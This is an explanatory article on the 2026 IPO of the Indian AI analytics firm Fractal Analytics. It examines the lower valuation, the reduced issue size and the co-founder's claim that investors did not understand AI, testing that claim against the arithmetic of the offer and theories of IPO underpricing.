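# Fractal Analytics' lower IPO valuation and its chief executive's claim that Indian investors did not understand AI

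## Fractal Analytics and how an Indian IPO is priced

Fractal Analytics is a Mumbai company that sells data analysis and artificial intelligence (AI) services to large firms. On 4 February 2026 it set a price band of ₹857 to ₹900 a share for its initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. The top of the band valued Fractal at ₹144.5 billion, or $1.59 billion, according to the Reuters story in DealStreetAsia's *India*. Its last private valuation was about $2.4 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's First AI Unicorn Fractal Analytics Files for $560 Million IPO*. On 5 February the newspaper Mint published an interview in which Srikanth Velamakanni, Fractal's co-founder and chief executive, said that investors did not understand complexity and that the market needed educating about AI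 (Bhattacharya and Shah, *AI story not well understood in Indian mkt*, 2026).

The price drew notice because no Indian company of this kind had gone public before. White & Case, the law firm that advised the banks on the sale, called Fractal the country's first "pure-play" AI firm to list, meaning one with no other line of business. Velamakanni hoped the listing would make it easier for other Indian AI firms to raise money, according to DealStreetAsia's *India's Fractal Analytics to ramp up R&D spend on AI*. In its *Price Band Advertisement* (2026), the notice that announced the terms, Fractal told bidders that no listed company in India or abroad had a similar business model. If so, investors also had little to compare it with.

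### The company and its owners

Fractal was incorporated on 28 March 2000 as Fractal Communications. Five classmates from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad put in ₹200,000 each and rented a flat in a Mumbai suburb to start a consumer internet business, according to Junior VC's *Can 25,000 Cr Fractal Take Enterprise AI from India Globally?* (2025). The dot-com crash ended that plan within months, and they turned to data analysis. Their first important job was for ICICI Bank, which until then had left consumer loans largely to the judgement of branch managers. Fractal built a scorecard that used past customer data to estimate how likely an applicant was to default.

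Indian clients liked pilots but hesitated over large contracts, so in 2005 the founders moved the commercial side to New York and kept the delivery work in Mumbai. The United States now brings in about 65% of revenue. A Junior VC lists later investments of $25 million from the private equity firm TA Associates in 2013, $100 million from Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund in 2016 and $360 million in January 2022, in a round that valued Fractal at more than $1 billion.

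Fractal sells clients help with decisions. The Daily Brief's *Is AI cannibalizing smartphones and laptops?*, an edition of a markets newsletter that also examined the IPO, gives the example of a company that sells protein bars. The company knows how often its customers buy and where they live, and it has to decide what to charge and which shops should carry more stock at which times. Fractal builds statistical models that estimate the likely result of each choice. The client tries one, the new sales figures go back into the model, and the estimate improves. Fractal Analytics' *Sharper Supply Chains with Smart AI Modeling* (2023) describes a real client with a similar problem, a manufacturer that had to fill 99% of an e-commerce giant's erratic orders and carried costly surplus stock as a result.

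How much of this is AI is debatable. Most of the work in Fractal's market is still cleaning, joining and charting data, and The Daily Brief concluded that Fractal is at its core an analytics company, though it uses machine learning heavily. Investors who saw a good analytics firm under an AI label might therefore have understood the business well enough, which would weaken Velamakanni's complaint.

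The company reports two divisions. Fractal.ai sells services and software products to large clients, and most of the products run on Cogentiq, its platform for building AI agents. Fractal Alpha holds separate AI businesses, started or bought by the company, that sell subscriptions or licences. Fractal Analytics' *Abridged Prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of ₹27.04 billion for Fractal.ai and ₹0.64 billion for Fractal Alpha in FY25, the Indian financial year that ended on 31 March 2025. Group revenue that year was ₹27.65 billion and profit was ₹2.21 billion, after a loss of ₹0.55 billion the year before. Ten clients supplied more than half of Fractal.ai's revenue.

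Private equity funds owned more of Fractal than its founders did. Before the IPO, the American firm TPG held 25.5% and Quinag Bidco held 18.6%. Entrepreneur India's *Fractal Analytics Scales Down IPO; Sets Price Band at INR 857–900* (2026) links Quinag Bidco to the private equity firm Apax Partners, and an Apax partner, Rohan Haldea, chaired Fractal's board. The GLM Family Trust, which had received its original shares as a gift, held 15.6%. Velamakanni, his co-founder Pranay Agrawal, and the family members and trusts grouped with them together held about 18%.

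Quinag Bidco had paid an average of ₹173 a share and TPG ₹642, according to Fractal Analytics. At ₹900 a share, both funds would make money even with the company priced below its last private valuation. TPG would gain about 40% and Quinag Bidco about 420%.

### From draft prospectus to first trade

Indian offer documents and newspapers give large sums in crore. One crore is 10 million, so an issue of ₹2,834 crore is ₹28.34 billion.

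To start an Indian IPO, a company files a draft prospectus with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Fractal's draft, dated 12 August 2025, proposed an issue of ₹49 billion, according to The Week's *AI solutions provider Fractal Analytics files draft papers* (2025). SEBI checks such a draft against its rules on disclosure and investor protection, and companies usually circulate it to potential investors for a first reaction, according to *Understanding DRHP, RHP and Prospectus*, a guide from the National Institute of Securities Markets. SEBI does not judge whether the shares are worth the money. Under its standard disclaimer, its observations on the documents are not an approval of the securities.

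After the review the company issues a red herring prospectus, the near-final version. Fractal's is dated 2 February 2026, and by then the issue had shrunk to ₹28.34 billion. The total had two parts:

- A fresh issue of ₹10.24 billion, in which Fractal sold new shares and kept the money. It planned to put ₹3.55 billion into research, sales and marketing at Fractal Alpha and ₹2.65 billion into repaying the debts of its American subsidiary, with most of the rest for new offices, laptops and acquisitions.
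- An offer for sale of ₹18.10 billion, in which existing owners sold shares and took the money. Quinag Bidco sold ₹8.81 billion, TPG and the GLM Family Trust ₹4.5 billion each, and a couple with a small holding the remainder. Velamakanni and Agrawal sold nothing.

Almost two thirds of what the public paid thus went to earlier investors.

The company and the banks that run the sale then set the price band, the range within which investors may bid, based on their judgment of demand. Fractal's banks were Kotak Mahindra Capital, Morgan Stanley, Axis Capital and Goldman Sachs. Its band was only ₹43 wide, or 5% of the lower end. Fractal could still have revised the band, which would have extended bidding by at least three working days, but in practice most of the pricing was done before the public could bid.

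On Friday 6 February, Fractal allotted shares to anchor investors, the institutions that buy at a fixed price on the working day before public bidding opens. They paid ₹900 a share, the top of the price band. The rules let the company and its banks choose the anchors and give them up to 60% of the institutional quota, with a third of the anchor shares reserved for Indian mutual funds. Fractal gave them the full 60%.

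Public bidding ran from Monday 9 to Wednesday 11 February. Bidders do not hand over cash at this stage. Their bank blocks the sum in their account and releases whatever they turn out not to need. The smallest bid was for 16 shares, or ₹14,400 at the top price. Each class of bidder had its own quota, which applied to the issue after Fractal had put aside ₹0.6 billion of shares for employees at a discount of ₹85 each:

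| Class | Who they are | Share of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Funds, banks and insurers, anchors included | At least 75% |
| Non-institutional | Individuals and firms bidding above ₹200,000 | At most 15% |
| Retail | Individuals bidding up to ₹200,000 | At most 10% |

The 75% floor applies to companies that fail SEBI's test of past operating profit. Fractal failed it because it made losses before tax and exceptional items in both FY23 and FY24. If Fractal had been unable to place 75% with institutions, it would have had to refund every bidder, however strong retail demand was. Professional investors' opinion of Fractal therefore counted most, and any claim that investors misread the company has to apply to them first.

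Demand is usually measured by subscription, the number of shares bid for divided by the number on offer. The published figure excludes the anchor investors' shares, which were about 45% of Fractal's offer outside the employee quota. Traders also watch the grey market premium, the amount above the offer price that buyers pay for IPO shares in unofficial trading before listing. Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics IPO* (2026) calls that premium unreliable and recommends the stock exchanges' subscription figures instead. But the allotment notice from Fractal Analytics (2026) warns in capitals that subscription indicates neither the later market price nor the prospects of the business.

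The company allotted the shares to bidders on 12 February at a final price of ₹900. If a class of bidders asks for more shares than its quota, its members get only part of what they asked for. If it asks for fewer, the leftover shares can go to other classes, unless they come from the 75% reserved for institutions.

Trading began on Monday 16 February on India's two main exchanges, BSE and the National Stock Exchange. Buyers and sellers then set the price, so the first day gives an early test of the offer price. If a company and its owners sell 30 shares at ₹10 and the shares close that day at ₹12, the sellers have missed out on ₹2 a share, or ₹60 in total, which bankers call money left on the table.

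### Issue size, valuation and the price-to-earnings multiple

Reports of an IPO give two large rupee figures, the issue size and the valuation. The issue size is the value of the shares being sold, while the valuation is the value of all the company's shares. If a company with 100 shares creates 20 new ones and sells them at ₹10 each, and an early investor sells 10 existing shares at the same price, the issue size is 30 times ₹10, or ₹300. The pre-issue valuation counts only the original 100 shares, which are worth ₹1,000 at that price. The post-issue valuation includes the 20 new shares and comes to ₹1,200. The extra ₹200 is the cash the company raised by selling the new shares. The investor's sale doesn't change the valuation because those 10 shares already existed.

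Fractal had 160.6 million shares before the IPO and about 172 million after it. The same price band therefore gave four valuations:

| | At ₹857 a share | At ₹900 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-issue valuation | ₹137.6 billion | ₹144.5 billion |
| Post-issue valuation | ₹147.9 billion | ₹154.8 billion |

News reports used both rows. Reuters took the pre-issue ₹144.5 billion, while the Indian agency PTI, in The Free Press Journal's *Fractal Analytics Fixes ₹857-900 Price Band For ₹2,834 Crore IPO* (2026), gave the post-issue figure of nearly ₹155 billion. Both are correct, but a comparison with an earlier valuation has to use the same basis for each figure, or the gap will be off by about ₹10 billion. The ₹28.34 billion issue was about 18% of the enlarged company. Fractal could have halved the issue size without changing its valuation much, or cut its valuation and still sold shares worth the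 same amount.

A valuation alone does not show whether a share is expensive, so investors commonly use the price-to-earnings multiple (P/E), which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. If the invented company earns ₹60 a year, each of its 120 shares earns ₹0.50. At a price of ₹10, the P/E is 20, so a buyer pays ₹20 for each ₹1 of yearly profit. Investors accept a high P/E when they expect profit to grow, because higher profit will lower the P/E calculated on the price they paid.

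At ₹900 a share, Fractal's P/E was 67, based on FY25 profit of ₹13.36 a share. That is the company's own figure, and it counts the shares that would exist if staff and others used their rights to acquire more. Without those shares, the P/E is 62. Dividing the post-issue valuation by the year's profit gives 70, because the valuation includes the new shares but the profit doesn't include a year's return on the money they raised. On 3 February, the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies, had a P/E of 22. Fractal's profit per share would have to triple for its P/E to fall to that level at the same share price.

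## How far the valuation fell: offer documents and reported targets

Fractal priced its IPO shares at ₹900, 19% below the ₹1,110 that investors had paid in July 2025. Press figures show a steeper fall in the whole company's valuation over the same seven months, from $2.4 billion to $1.59 billion, or 34%. The percentages differ partly because the rupee weakened and partly because the $2.4 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the price and number of Fractal's shares.

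### Completed deals and reported hopes

Fractal first planned to go public in 2021 but shelved the idea because the market was weak, according to Inc42's *Fractal Analytics Bags $170 Mn Via Secondary Sale At $2.4 Bn Valuation*. TPG invested $360 million in Fractal in January 2022, according to TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India*. Inc42 puts Fractal's valuation in the TPG deal at $1.55 billion but dates the deal to 2023.

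The next completed deal was a secondary sale in July 2025. Apax sold part of its holding to 22 institutions, so Fractal received none of the money. A source told Inc42 that Apax sold a 6% stake for $170 million, at a valuation of $2.44 billion. Those numbers don't quite match, because at that valuation 6% would cost $146 million and $170 million would buy 7%. The broadcaster NDTV Profit reported a price of $150 million, which is closer to the value of a 6% stake.

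Another source told Inc42 that the IPO could value Fractal at $3 billion. Press reports put the hoped-for valuation above $3.5 billion in August, when Fractal filed its draft prospectus, and at about $3 billion in October. An Indian draft prospectus does not state a price, so Fractal was not committed to any of these valuations.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | TPG invests $360 million | Above $1 billion | Completed deal |
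| July 2025 | Apax sells shares to 22 institutions | $2.4 billion | Completed deal |
| July 2025 | Source speaks to Inc42 about the IPO | $3 billion | Reported hope |
| August 2025 | Press reports around the draft prospectus | Above $3.5 billion | Reported hope |
| October 2025 | Press reports | About $3 billion | Reported hope |
| February 2026 | IPO at the top of the band | ₹144.5 billion ($1.59 billion) pre-issue; ₹154.8 billion ($1.71 billion) post-issue | Completed deal |

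The July sale created no new shares, so the comparable figure is the pre-issue valuation of ₹144.5 billion, which excludes the 11.4 million shares Fractal issued in the IPO.

An IPO valuation target usually includes the money being raised, so the reported targets are better compared with Fractal's post-issue valuation of $1.71 billion. This was 43% below $3 billion and 51% below $3.5 billion. No investor had bought shares at those target valuations, so none lost money when Fractal fell short of them.

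### What a share cost in July 2025

The price per share is the firmest evidence about the July sale. Fractal Analytics' *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), the part of the prospectus that justifies the price band, lists five cash transfers between 14 and 25 July at ₹5,550 a share. On 29 July the company gave shareholders four free shares for each one they held, so the earlier price was equivalent to ₹1,110 a share. The top of the price band was 19% below that adjusted price, and the bottom, ₹857, was 23% below it.

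In *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes*, Kapoor mistook ₹1,110, the price of the July trades, for the top of an earlier price band that Fractal had then lowered.

The five transfers totalled ₹2.04 billion, or about $23 million at the rate of roughly ₹87 to the dollar that Inc42 used that month. This is about a seventh of the reported $170 million. Fractal Analytics had to list only the last five sales involving its founders, the IPO's selling shareholders or investors with the right to nominate directors, so Apax may have sold the rest of its stake earlier, possibly at a different price. The company also reported that sales of this kind had not reached 5% of its shares in any 30-day period during the 18 months before the prospectus. So either Apax sold its 6% over more than 30 days or the press overstated the stake.

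The $2.44 billion valuation is also hard to reconcile with the number of shares. At ₹1,110 a share, Fractal's 160.6 million shares would have been worth ₹178 billion, or about $2.05 billion. Adding the 9.3 million shares that staff could already acquire through options brings the total to about $2.17 billion. A valuation of $2.44 billion at that price would require about 191 million shares. The figure may also include options that staff could not yet use. If so, the same 191 million shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the IPO price, a fall of 22% in dollars. Alternatively, some July buyers may have paid more than ₹1,110, in which case the share price fell by more than 19% for them.

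A valuation based on a private sale applies the price of a few shares to the whole company. The five listed transfers covered 1.1% of Fractal, while the IPO offered 17 times as many shares, or 18% of the enlarged company, at a single price. A seller can place a small block with the investors who think most highly of a business, but a much larger sale also has to attract investors who are less keen. This could explain some of the 19% fall even if nobody changed their mind about Fractal.

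Inc42 named Trust Investment Advisors, Gaja Capital and Neo Asset Management as the three largest buyers in July. All three are Indian firms, so Indian professionals had paid more for Fractal than the IPO price, which matters for Velamakanni's complaint. A Gaja fund held 1.54 million shares just before the IPO, according to Fractal Analytics. If it paid ₹1,110 for all of them, it was down ₹324 million at the offer price. But Mint presented the complaint as one about public-market investors, and a private equity firm such as Gaja may study a single company more closely than a fund that follows hundreds of listed ones.

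In the price band notice, Fractal Analytics put the average cost of shares acquired over the previous year at ₹83, within a range from nil to ₹644, so ₹900 was almost 11 times that average. But the July trades at ₹1,110 took place within the same year and were far above the top of the range, so the range must leave out what the July buyers paid. It probably covers only shares acquired by the founders, the selling shareholders and investors with board rights. The average also counts the free shares of July 2025 as acquisitions at nil, which lowers it.

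The prospectus also gives a past price of ₹304 for 22.6 million shares issued in January 2026. Those shares replaced convertible preference shares, which holders could exchange for ordinary stock. The ₹304 figure is based on what investors originally paid for the preference shares, so it does not indicate Fractal's value in 2026. The company's independent directors cited these acquisition costs, along with measures of business performance, when they declared the price band justified on 3 February. Of the past prices in the offer documents, only ₹1,110 shows what outside investors had recently paid.

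### Where a 26% discount could come from

Mint's coverage is the reputed source of another figure, a discount of 26%, whose base is unclear. The opening of the interview by Bhattacharya and Shah mentions a lower valuation without a percentage. A blog reposted an article, *Fractal Analytics' 70x IPO* (2026), on the day bidding opened, under a headline that breaks off after "Debuting At A 26". Its text names no earlier valuation. The base therefore has to be inferred from the arithmetic:

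| Starting point | IPO figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| ₹1,110 a share | ₹900 a share | 19% |
| $2.4 billion | $1.59 billion, pre-issue | 34% |
| $2.4 billion | $1.71 billion, post-issue | 29% |
| ₹209 billion ($2.4 billion at July's exchange rate) | ₹144.5 billion, pre-issue | 31% |
| ₹209 billion ($2.4 billion at July's exchange rate) | ₹154.8 billion, post-issue | 26% |
| $3 billion, reported hope | $1.71 billion, post-issue | 43% |

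Only the fall from ₹209 billion to ₹154.8 billion comes to 26%. Inc42's more exact figure of $2.44 billion would make it 27%, so the match is close but doesn't prove that a journalist calculated it this way. If one did, the comparison is flawed, because the IPO valuation includes cash from new shares and the July valuation doesn't. Excluding that cash from both valuations, the fall was 31% in rupees.

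The same fall is larger in dollars, at 34%, because the rupee lost about 4% against the dollar between the two deals. That currency loss mattered to an American fund that accounts in dollars, but it was unrelated to Indian investors' understanding of AI.

The 19% fall is the most useful of these figures for judging the market's view of Fractal. It compares prices for the same share in the same currency, and an accountant certified the July price. However, the figure is based on only five transfers.

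### Profit multiples of 67, 70 and 109

The "70x" in the blog's headline is the post-issue valuation divided by FY25 profit. The official P/E of 67 uses the same year's profit, so it matters little to an investor which figure is used.

INDmoney's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listed at 2.7% Discount* (2026) gives a third, much higher figure, a P/E of 109.1 on annualised profit. Fractal earned ₹709 million in the six months to September 2025. Doubling that to estimate a full year's profit gives ₹1.418 billion, and the post-issue valuation was 109 times that amount.

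Doubling first-half profit works only if the two halves of the year are similar, and in FY25 they were not. Fractal earned ₹729 million in the first half and ₹1,477 million in the second. Doubling the first half would have given ₹1.46 billion, but the full-year profit was ₹2.21 billion. If FY26 had followed the same pattern as FY25, its profit would have been about ₹2.15 billion and the P/E about 72.

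So 109 probably overstates how expensive the shares were, but it does reflect a real problem. First-half profit was 3% lower than a year earlier, and anyone who paid ₹900 based on FY25 results had to trust that the second half would again be far better than the first. The July buyers had decided to buy before those six months were over.

The earlier valuations were also ambitious relative to earnings. At ₹1,110 a share, Fractal's P/E would have been 83 by the company's own method. At July's exchange rate, a $3 billion valuation would have been 118 times FY25 profit, and a $3.5 billion valuation would have been 138 times. An investor could have agreed with everything Velamakanni said about AI and still been unwilling to pay those prices.

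### The smaller issue and the owners who sold

Separately from the lower valuation, Fractal cut its issue size by 42%. DealStreetAsia reported that Velamakanni linked the cut to advice to "leave money on the table".

The draft prospectus had proposed a fresh issue of ₹12.79 billion and an offer for sale of ₹36.21 billion, as Paul (2025), in *AI Firm Fractal Analytics’ ₹49 Billion IPO Set To Test India’s Tech*, and Upstox's *Upcoming IPO* (2025) both reported. Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* adds what each owner meant to sell. Against the final amounts, the changes were very uneven:

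| | Draft, August 2025 | Final, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh issue** | ₹12.79 billion | ₹10.24 billion | −20% |
| **Offer for sale** | ₹36.21 billion | ₹18.10 billion | −50% |
| TPG | ₹19.99 billion | ₹4.50 billion | −77% |
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | ₹14.62 billion | ₹8.81 billion | −40% |
| GLM Family Trust | ₹1.29 billion | ₹4.50 billion | +249% |
| Satya Kumari and Rao Venkateswara Remala | ₹0.30 billion | ₹0.30 billion | None |
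| **Whole issue** | ₹49.00 billion | ₹28.34 billion | −42% |

TPG accounts for three quarters of the reduction. It also had the least to gain from selling at ₹900, which returned 1.4 times its money, compared with 5.2 times for Apax, according to Entrackr's *Fractal IPO to fetch over 5X returns for Apax Partners*. The Remalas, a couple who were angel investors in Fractal at ₹2 a share, made 450 times their money.

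TPG's return was even lower in dollars. A dollar cost about ₹75 when TPG invested in January 2022 and nearly ₹91 at the time of the IPO, which reduces a 40% gain in rupees to about 16% over four years. TPG kept 38.3 million shares. It may have decided to wait because it considered the price too low, but its decision would fit equally well if the banks had doubted that the market could absorb ₹49 billion of shares. Fractal's large owners did not all respond to the lower price in the same way. The GLM Family Trust, which had paid nothing for its holding, more than tripled its sale.

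The lower price alone accounts for some of the reduction in the issue's size, because the same number of shares raises less money. At a $3 billion valuation, a share would have cost about ₹1,550 and an issue of ₹49 billion would have been about 19% of the company, close to the actual 18%. Quinag Bidco would have needed to sell about 9.5 million shares to raise its planned ₹14.62 billion. It sold 9.8 million for ₹8.81 billion, so the 40% drop in its proceeds need not mean that it held any shares back. TPG clearly did hold some back, because it would have sold 12.9 million shares at the higher price but actually sold 5 million.

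The owners who sold shares received ₹210 less per share than they would have at July's price of ₹1,110. The difference came to ₹2.06 billion for Quinag Bidco and ₹1.05 billion each for TPG and the GLM Family Trust. Velamakanni and the other owners who kept their shares were diluted more, meaning their percentage of the company shrank further, because Fractal Analytics had to issue more new stock. It issued 11.4 million shares to raise ₹10.24 billion, when about 9.2 million would have been enough at ₹1,110. The additional 2.2 million shares amount to 1.3% of the company.

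## What the chief executive said about Indian investors

In the week before bidding opened, Velamakanni gave two explanations for the lower price. He told Mint that investors did not understand complexity, which implies that the market forced the discount on Fractal, but he told Reuters that he had taken advice to "leave money on the table", which implies that the company chose it. Both could be partly true, since a company may cut its price because it expects wary buyers, but they lead to different expectations about the bids and the share price.

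### The February interviews

Mint published its interview with Velamakanni on 5 February, the day after Fractal announced the price band. "Investors don't understand complexity. They don't like complexity," he said. He added that the market badly needed educating about AI because "there are not a lot of AI stocks out there". Bhattacharya and Shah paraphrased him as believing that public-market investors did not yet fully understand the AI sector.

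The word "Indian" comes from Mint's headline. In the quoted passage, Velamakanni spoke only of "investors" and "the market". The headline is a fair reading of a remark to an Indian newspaper about an Indian listing, but foreign funds could bid too, and he did not exclude them. He also did not say that the complexity he meant was limited to AI. An investor could understand AI well and still find Fractal's mix of services, products and subscriptions hard to value.

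Velamakanni spoke to Reuters in the same week. In its 11 February story, carried by DealStreetAsia, Reuters quotes only the phrase about money on the table and paraphrases the reason given, that AI is a new investment category. Reuters also linked the advice to the 42% cut in the issue size, although the phrase normally refers to a low price.

In Kapoor's fuller version, Velamakanni credited "good advice from our bankers and top fund managers" for the decision to leave "a lot of money on the table", and he was talking about the price. Iyer's *Fractal IPO* adds that existing investors wanted to keep their shares for longer, which would explain a smaller issue even if the company wasn't being generous to new buyers. Both articles appeared on Whalesbook, a website that carries a warning that some of its content may be AI-generated and wrong. Iyer's article makes the same mistake as Kapoor's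 about an earlier price band and contains leftover citation placeholders. The evidence that fund managers gave the advice is therefore weak, but Reuters also reported the phrase about money on the table.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Velamakanni's account combines separate claims: investors lacked understanding, they lacked comparable shares, and Fractal priced its shares low on purpose.

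The chief executive's claim that Indian investors did not understand AI can explain the lower valuation only when combined with the other half of his remark, that investors dislike complexity and so want a discount for it. A lack of understanding does not by itself lower a price. Many buyers of internet shares in the late 1990s understood little about the companies and overpaid.

The shortage of comparable shares could also have worked in Fractal's favour. *Fractal Analytics' 70x IPO* presented the lack of a listed Indian peer as part of the attraction, and Infinity Compliance reposted a story that called the IPO a rare chance to buy into a sizeable AI business. Investors could also compare Fractal with companies abroad. According to Kapoor, Velamakanni pointed to the American software company Palantir and saw its progress as validation for Fractal's Cogentiq platform.

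Another explanation is that investors understood the business and thought it was worth less. SBICAP Securities (2026), an Indian brokerage, gave the IPO a neutral rating. It put the P/E at 73.7, based on the pre-issue valuation and profit of ₹1.96 billion, and listed Fractal's dependence on ten clients as a risk. Reuters reported that the brokerage called the valuation elevated for a company whose revenue had grown by 18% a year between FY23 and FY25. Two analysts told Reuters that the valuation had made investors cautious. Investors could object to the valuation on these grounds however well they understood AI.

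Some investors may have held back because they had thought about AI and, rightly or wrongly, reached a different conclusion from Velamakanni's. Vipul Bhowar of the advisory firm Waterfield Advisors told Reuters that the IPO came at a time of concern about how tools such as those of Anthropic, the American AI developer, would affect data analytics and software businesses. If clients could do more of the analysis themselves, they might pay Fractal less.

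Later in the year, Dharmesh Kant, head of equity research at Cholamandalam Securities, said that investors would still back a good company at the right valuation. He was discussing the IPO market as a whole after weak debuts by Fractal and others, in a Reuters story reposted on Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics* page.

The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Bidding | First days of trading | Later months |
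|---|---|---|---|
| Investors did not understand Fractal | AI specialists bid heavily while generalist funds and individuals hold back | Weak, because the same doubters set the price | The share price rises faster than profit as investors learn |
| Investors had no comparable shares | Every class is cautious | Large swings in both directions | The price steadies, and may rise when similar companies list |
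| Fractal chose a low price | Bids far exceed the shares on offer in every class | A clear jump above ₹900 | No further rise beyond what results justify |
| Investors understood Fractal and valued it lower | Demand is modest at ₹900, including from professionals | Close to the offer price or below it | The price follows profit and news about AI's effect on the industry |

Fractal's shares could trade weakly at first whether investors misunderstood AI or understood it but disagreed with Velamakanni about the company's value, so the later months matter more. A rising share price would still prove little, because higher profits would lift it either way. A rising P/E would be better evidence of misunderstanding, provided that the P/Es of similar companies had not risen too. If Fractal's P/E stayed low, Velamakanni could still say that investors did not yet understand AI. No one can refute his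 claim without a time limit, and he did not give one in the quoted remarks.

Comparing foreign and Indian bidders is another way to test the chief executive's claim. If Indian investors in particular did not understand AI, foreign funds with experience of AI shares at home should have been keener to buy than Indian funds.

### Why companies sell shares too cheaply

Economists call an IPO underpriced when the shares close above the offer price on their first day. Loughran and Ritter (2002), in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table*, measured the cost to the sellers as:

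Money left on the table = number of shares sold × (first-day closing price − offer price)

The original owners bear that cost, as an invented example shows. Its starting figures come from a slide presentation of the same title by Ritter (2019). A company's original owners hold 78 million shares and sell none. The company raises $390 million by issuing new shares and is worth $1,404 million afterwards. At an offer price of $13, it has to issue 30 million shares, making 108 million in all, each worth $13, so it leaves no money on the table. At $10, it has to issue 39 million, so the same $1,404 million is spread over 117 million shares, which trade at $12. The new investors gain $2 on each of their 39 million shares, or $78 million. The original owners lose the same amount, because their holding is worth $936 million instead of $1,014 million.

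Existing owners who sell shares in the IPO bear the loss on those shares directly. That would have applied to almost two thirds of Fractal's issue.

IPOs are commonly underpriced. Ritter put the average first-day gain on American IPOs at 16% for the ten years to June 2019. KPMG's *IPOs in India* (2025) gives an average of 29% for India's main exchanges in FY25. If Fractal's shares were still worth ₹1,110, their price in July 2025, buyers at ₹900 could expect a gain of 23%. That is slightly below the Indian average, so ordinary underpricing could explain the lower price without Velamakanni's claim that investors did not understand AI.

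Several theories try to explain why sellers accept this loss. Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) assumes that some bidders know more than others. Informed investors bid only for IPOs worth more than the offer price, so uninformed investors face a winner's curse, in which they have to share the good IPOs but get all they want of the bad ones.

Suppose half of all IPOs sell shares worth ₹12, the other half sell shares worth ₹8, and every share costs ₹10. An uninformed investor bids for 100 shares in one IPO of each kind. Informed bidders compete for the ₹12 shares, so the investor gets only 50 of them and gains ₹100. The investor gets all 100 of the ₹8 shares and loses ₹200. To break even, the investor would need an offer price of about ₹9.33, even though the average share is worth ₹10. *Why would an issuer underprice its shares in an IPO?* explains that companies accept this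 discount because they need uninformed investors' money to sell the whole issue.

Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found evidence against this theory. Institutions, supposedly the informed bidders, did not manage to avoid overpriced IPOs.

*How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt, 1989) instead treats underpricing as payment for information. Before a bank sets the price, it asks its regular institutional investors what they would pay. A fund that thinks highly of the company has a reason to hide this, because saying so would raise the price. The bank therefore rewards favourable reports with larger allotments and raises the price by less than the good news warrants. Because it can also shut an unhelpful fund out of later IPOs, it doesn't have to underprice as much to get honest answers. The threat of exclusion would explain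 what Hanley and Wilhelm found, since a fund may accept some poor issues to keep its access to the good ones.

The theory does not fit Velamakanni's account well. Bad news lowers the price a fund will pay, so the fund has no reason to hide it and the bank need not reward the fund for reporting it. Underpricing should therefore be greatest when institutions are enthusiastic and the price goes up. An IPO priced below earlier hopes, as Fractal's was, should be underpriced only slightly, if at all.

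Loughran and Ritter asked why company owners rarely complain about leaving money on the table in an IPO. The average American IPO in their study left $9.1 million, about twice what the company paid its banks. They drew on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss against a reference point, such as what they expected. If a founder expects shares to be worth $10, sells some at $12 and sees them close at $15, the founder has lost $3 on each share sold but is richer than expected, and the pleasant surprise outweighs the loss. The theory also explains why companies leave more money on the table after the stock market has risen.

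Velamakanni held 7.4 million shares, according to Infinity Compliance. They were worth ₹6.66 billion at the offer price, ₹1.55 billion less than at July's price. He had paid an average of only ₹65 a share, so he still had a large gain. His complaint to Mint makes more sense if he was comparing the offer price with the price he had hoped for.

The theory closest to his remark about a new investment category is in Beatty and Ritter's *Investment Banking, Reputation, and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (1986). They showed that expected underpricing rises with investors' uncertainty about a company's value. Banks enforce the discount because they would lose investors if they priced shares too high and companies if they priced them too low. Rock's theory is closer to the Mint remark, as it depends on some investors knowing less than others. However, it fits Fractal awkwardly because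 at least 75% of the shares had to go to institutions. In both theories the uncertain buyers expect a gain on average, so a low price is the normal cost of selling to them and need not reflect a mistake by them.

Fractal closed at ₹847.15 on its first day, according to Caproasia's *India AI Company Fractal Analytics India NSE IPO Share Price Decreased -5.9%* (2026). For the 31.5 million shares sold, the formula gives about minus ₹1.7 billion, ignoring the staff discount. On this standard measure, the buyers overpaid, and Fractal and its owners left no money on the table. The concession may have been real when they set the price band and then disappeared as technology shares fell.

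### How much weight his explanation deserves

Velamakanni knew first-hand what bankers told him and what prospective investors asked. His remark to Mint also risked insulting the people whose money Fractal wanted, which gives some reason to think he believed it.

But he had an interest in the sale. Fractal Analytics' *Basis of Allotment* (2026) lists him as one of the company's five promoters, the Indian term for the people who control a company. He made both remarks days before bidding opened. Saying that the price leaves money on the table amounts to telling investors that the shares are a bargain. Blaming the market's inexperience also lets the company avoid the harder question of whether its earlier valuation was too high.

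The concession would also have cost him little. If the shares were worth ₹1,110, selling new ones at ₹900 would have reduced the value of his stake by only about ₹0.1 billion, because he sold none of his shares and all existing owners shared the dilution. TPG, Apax and the GLM Family Trust would have borne most of the cost.

The fund managers who advised Velamakanni also had an interest in the valuation, since fund managers buy IPO shares and benefit from a lower price. Entrepreneur India's *Fractal Analytics Raises INR 1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Indian mutual funds took about 38% of the anchor shares. Velamakanni did not name his advisers, so they may not have been among the buyers. Their advice could have been a fair warning about demand or an attempt to negotiate a lower price.

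Investment banks serve both the companies that sell shares and the investors who buy them. In *Equilibrium in the IPO Market*, Ritter (2011) doubts that theories based on gaps in information can explain how large underpricing is. He argues that banks want to underprice more than necessary and that weak competition lets them do it. Two of Fractal's banks, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, belong to groups that Entrepreneur also names among the anchor investors. Separate units of a bank usually make advisory and investment decisions independently, so this overlap doesn't prove that Fractal received bad advice.

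Fractal Analytics' prospectus described setting the price based on expected demand. That price could easily be the highest one at which the banks thought they could sell every share, so the method did not require generosity either.

### What he said after the listing

Velamakanni gave several television interviews in 2026, which the website CEOInterviews.AI transcribed. The transcripts misspell the name of Fractal's main platform, so their wording may not be exact.

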